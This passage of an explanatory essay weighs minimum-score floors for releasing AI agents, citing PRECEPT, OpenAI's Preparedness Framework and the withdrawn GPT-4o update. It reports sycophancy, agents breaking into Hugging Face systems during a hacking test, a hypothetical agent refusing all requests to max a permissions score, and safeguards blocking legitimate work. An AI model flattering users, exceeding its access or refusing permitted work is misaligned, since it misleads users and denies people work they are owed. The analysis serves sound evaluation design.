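The condition matters because a library can raise the share of secure, working programs while breaking others. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 51 work and 42 of those are secure. With a stricter library, 45 work and all 45 are secure. That is three more secure, working programs, but six fewer working programs overall. The floor of 48 working programs rules this library out. In an early trial, a library written by a model did something similar by teaching the agent to reject valid input.

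Guo and colleagues tested three coding agents, all running on the same open model, with 129 Python tasks from groups that the search had not used:

| | Working programs, without → with the library | Working and secure | Share of working programs that are secure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Codex** | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 98.5% |
| **Claude Code** | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 79.7% → 97.1% |
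| **Qwen Code** | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 81.9% → 97.8% |

Security improved greatly and none of the agents wrote fewer working programs. The same flaw also came back less often in later sessions, in 11.5% of attempts. ACE, a rival method that optimized the same combined score without this floor, reduced the share of working programs by four to seven percentage points.

It is less clear how much of the success came from the floor, because ACE differs from PRECEPT in many other ways. In a shorter run, Guo and colleagues removed all the tests that a revision normally has to pass, including the floor. The share of working programs was 48.1%, slightly above the 47.4% with the tests in place, but the share of working programs that were secure fell from 96.4% to 90.0%. In that run, at least, the tests mainly screened out revisions that did not help security.

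The floor also applied to the average over all tasks, so gains on other kinds of task could hide a loss on one. One principle was to fill in text templates with a Python function, but that function misread the templates in another group of tasks. When Codex opened that principle on those tasks, its programs failed their functional tests 72% of the time, and 33% otherwise, but the overall rate of working programs barely changed.

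The protection also did not extend to other kinds of work. On a second benchmark, with tasks in five programming languages, every library the researchers tried lowered the share of working programs by more than three percentage points. The library learned from Python did the most damage in C, C++ and JavaScript. On features for real software projects, no library made the code significantly more secure, and only 10.5% to 13.5% of the working programs passed their security tests.

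Even in the best result in the table, 1.5% of the working programs are insecure, and an attacker may need only one of them. The tests also cover only certain attacks, so a program that passes them may have other flaws.

### The cost of noise

If the company required a replacement to score at least as high as A on every task, it would reject most good agents. Suppose the replacement has the same true scores as A. Ignoring ties, it has an even chance of scoring lower than A on each task through bad luck. The chance that it doesn't score lower on any of the five tasks is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so the rule rejects it about 97% of the time. More test cases don't help, because one of two equally good agents will still score slightly higher.

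The company therefore needs a margin, and the size of the margin depends on how much testing it can afford. This table shows how often it would reject an equally good replacement if both agents had true scores of 66 on all five tasks:

| Largest fall allowed on any task | 50 cases per task | 500 cases per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 97% | 97% |
| 5 points | 83% | 22% |
| 10 points | 54% | 0.2% |
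| 20 points | 8% | almost never |

With 50 cases, even a ten-point margin rejects more than half of equally good agents. A 20-point margin fixes that, but a candidate that is truly ten points worse on permissions would pass the permissions test about 85% of the time. B would still fail it almost every time because its loss is so large. With 500 cases, the company could use a ten-point margin and rarely reject an equally good agent.

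It can also reduce the number of floors. If only permissions has a floor, a ten-point margin with 50 cases rejects an equally good agent about 15% of the time instead of 54%. The strict admission rule in Wang and colleagues' replay had a similar problem with noise.

The company must also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. In PRECEPT, a revision breaks the floor only if

measured change + 1.645 × standard error < −3 points.

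A revision passes with a measured loss of five points and a standard error of two, because −5 + 3.3 is −1.7. In the search, uncertainty counts in a revision's favor, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is some programs that don't work. For permissions, the company could instead subtract the 1.645 standard errors and require the result to stay above −3. With the same standard error, even a revision with no measured loss would then fail, so developers would have to run more tests before they could replace the agent.

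A fixed floor has the same problem with luck. On 50 cases, A, with a true score of 66, would score below 60 about 15% of the time, and a candidate with a true score of 50 would reach 60 about 10% of the time. If an automated search tried 50 such weaker candidates, at least one would almost certainly pass. The company should use fresh permissions cases to retest any agent a search returns, since the search may have found the luckiest candidate rather than a safe one.

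### Thresholds for each area of risk

Some AI developers already use floors when deciding whether to release a model, though they usually state them as limits on risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower in every area after safeguards. OpenAI explained that capabilities in different areas may not improve at the same rate, so a rise in any one should be enough to trigger its commitments.

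The rule appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, which sets a model's overall risk at its highest rating in any area. GPT-4o was borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, so its overall rating was medium. The persuasion rating itself rested on three of 12 comparisons in which the model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than people's writing, though they were no more persuasive overall.

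The medium rating didn't prevent release, but a high rating in one area would have. Averaging the ratings could have hidden that high rating. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, a model with one high rating and three low ones averages 1.5, which is better than medium.

Taking the highest risk is the same as taking the lowest safety score, so this is a worst-case rule. It avoids the problem with D's web research because the framework covers only areas where a failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI also defines each level by the harm that a model could help cause, so high ratings in different areas are roughly comparable, unlike raw scores on different tasks.

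OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has its own high and critical thresholds and required safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. One condition for tracking an area is that its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is similar to the first reason given above for not offsetting a loss.

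In 2026, concern about a single area, cybersecurity, delayed a major OpenAI model, Astra. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level in that area. It had also had a security incident in which agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating and reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A model gets that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

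The threshold may not have been the only cause of the delay, because the incident and the rating came so close together. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating, having decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. So the threshold works differently from the company's floor on permissions. Crossing the threshold requires OpenAI to add safeguards, and OpenAI's own leaders then judge whether those safeguards are sufficient.

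The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also deals with risks one at a time. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, then compare each estimate with criteria they set in advance.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A floor can't help if the relevant behaviour isn't part of the release decision. On April 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

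OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the release:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

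OpenAI chose to release the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial override the experts' judgment (Willison, 2025).

Two problems contributed. First, there was no score for sycophancy, so no aggregation rule could have taken it into account. Second, the experts had given a warning, but the people making the decision let good results elsewhere outweigh it, even without a formula. Users' approval was an especially poor reason to override the warning, because people often like flattery, and a thumbs-up doesn't show that the advice was good for them.

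Something similar may have happened in training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals and chooses their relative weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Some of OpenAI's safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. After the withdrawal, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also accepted that a tester's judgement could serve as evidence in place of a score. A veto based on judgement is harder to apply consistently than a minimum score, but a company can use it before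 anyone has built the right test.

### Refusals and untested harms

One objection to floors is that they reward agents for doing nothing. An agent that refuses every request never oversteps its permissions, so it could score 100 on permissions and zero on the other four tasks. If its only rivals were B and C, a floor of 60 on permissions would force the company to choose this useless agent, whose mean is 20.

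Adding a floor on useful work would exclude it. The permissions test should also include cases where the user has clearly allowed an action, and count a refusal there as a failure. PRECEPT does both in its own setting. It counts a program as secure only if the program also works, and it sets a floor on the number of working programs.

Evidence from Astra suggests that better safety need not mean more refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI also warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A company that counts only prevented harms will miss these disruptions, so it should also record how often its safeguards interrupt harmless jobs.

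The more serious objection is that floors cover only what somebody has thought to test. In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. That month it also moved persuasion, which had determined GPT-4o's overall rating, out of its Preparedness Framework and into other policies. Rabanser and colleagues warn that organisations that treat good reliability scores as sufficient, rather than merely necessary, could use them to justify deploying an agent too early.

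Other aggregation rules have the same blind spot, but people may trust a floor more than they should, because an agent that passes can look officially safe. The company can rely less on the test by limiting what the agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch its mistakes, and they recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. The company could also store its backups where the agent cannot access them. If the agent then deleted a database, the company might lose a few hours of work instead of the business, and it could reasonably weigh that loss against better code repair.
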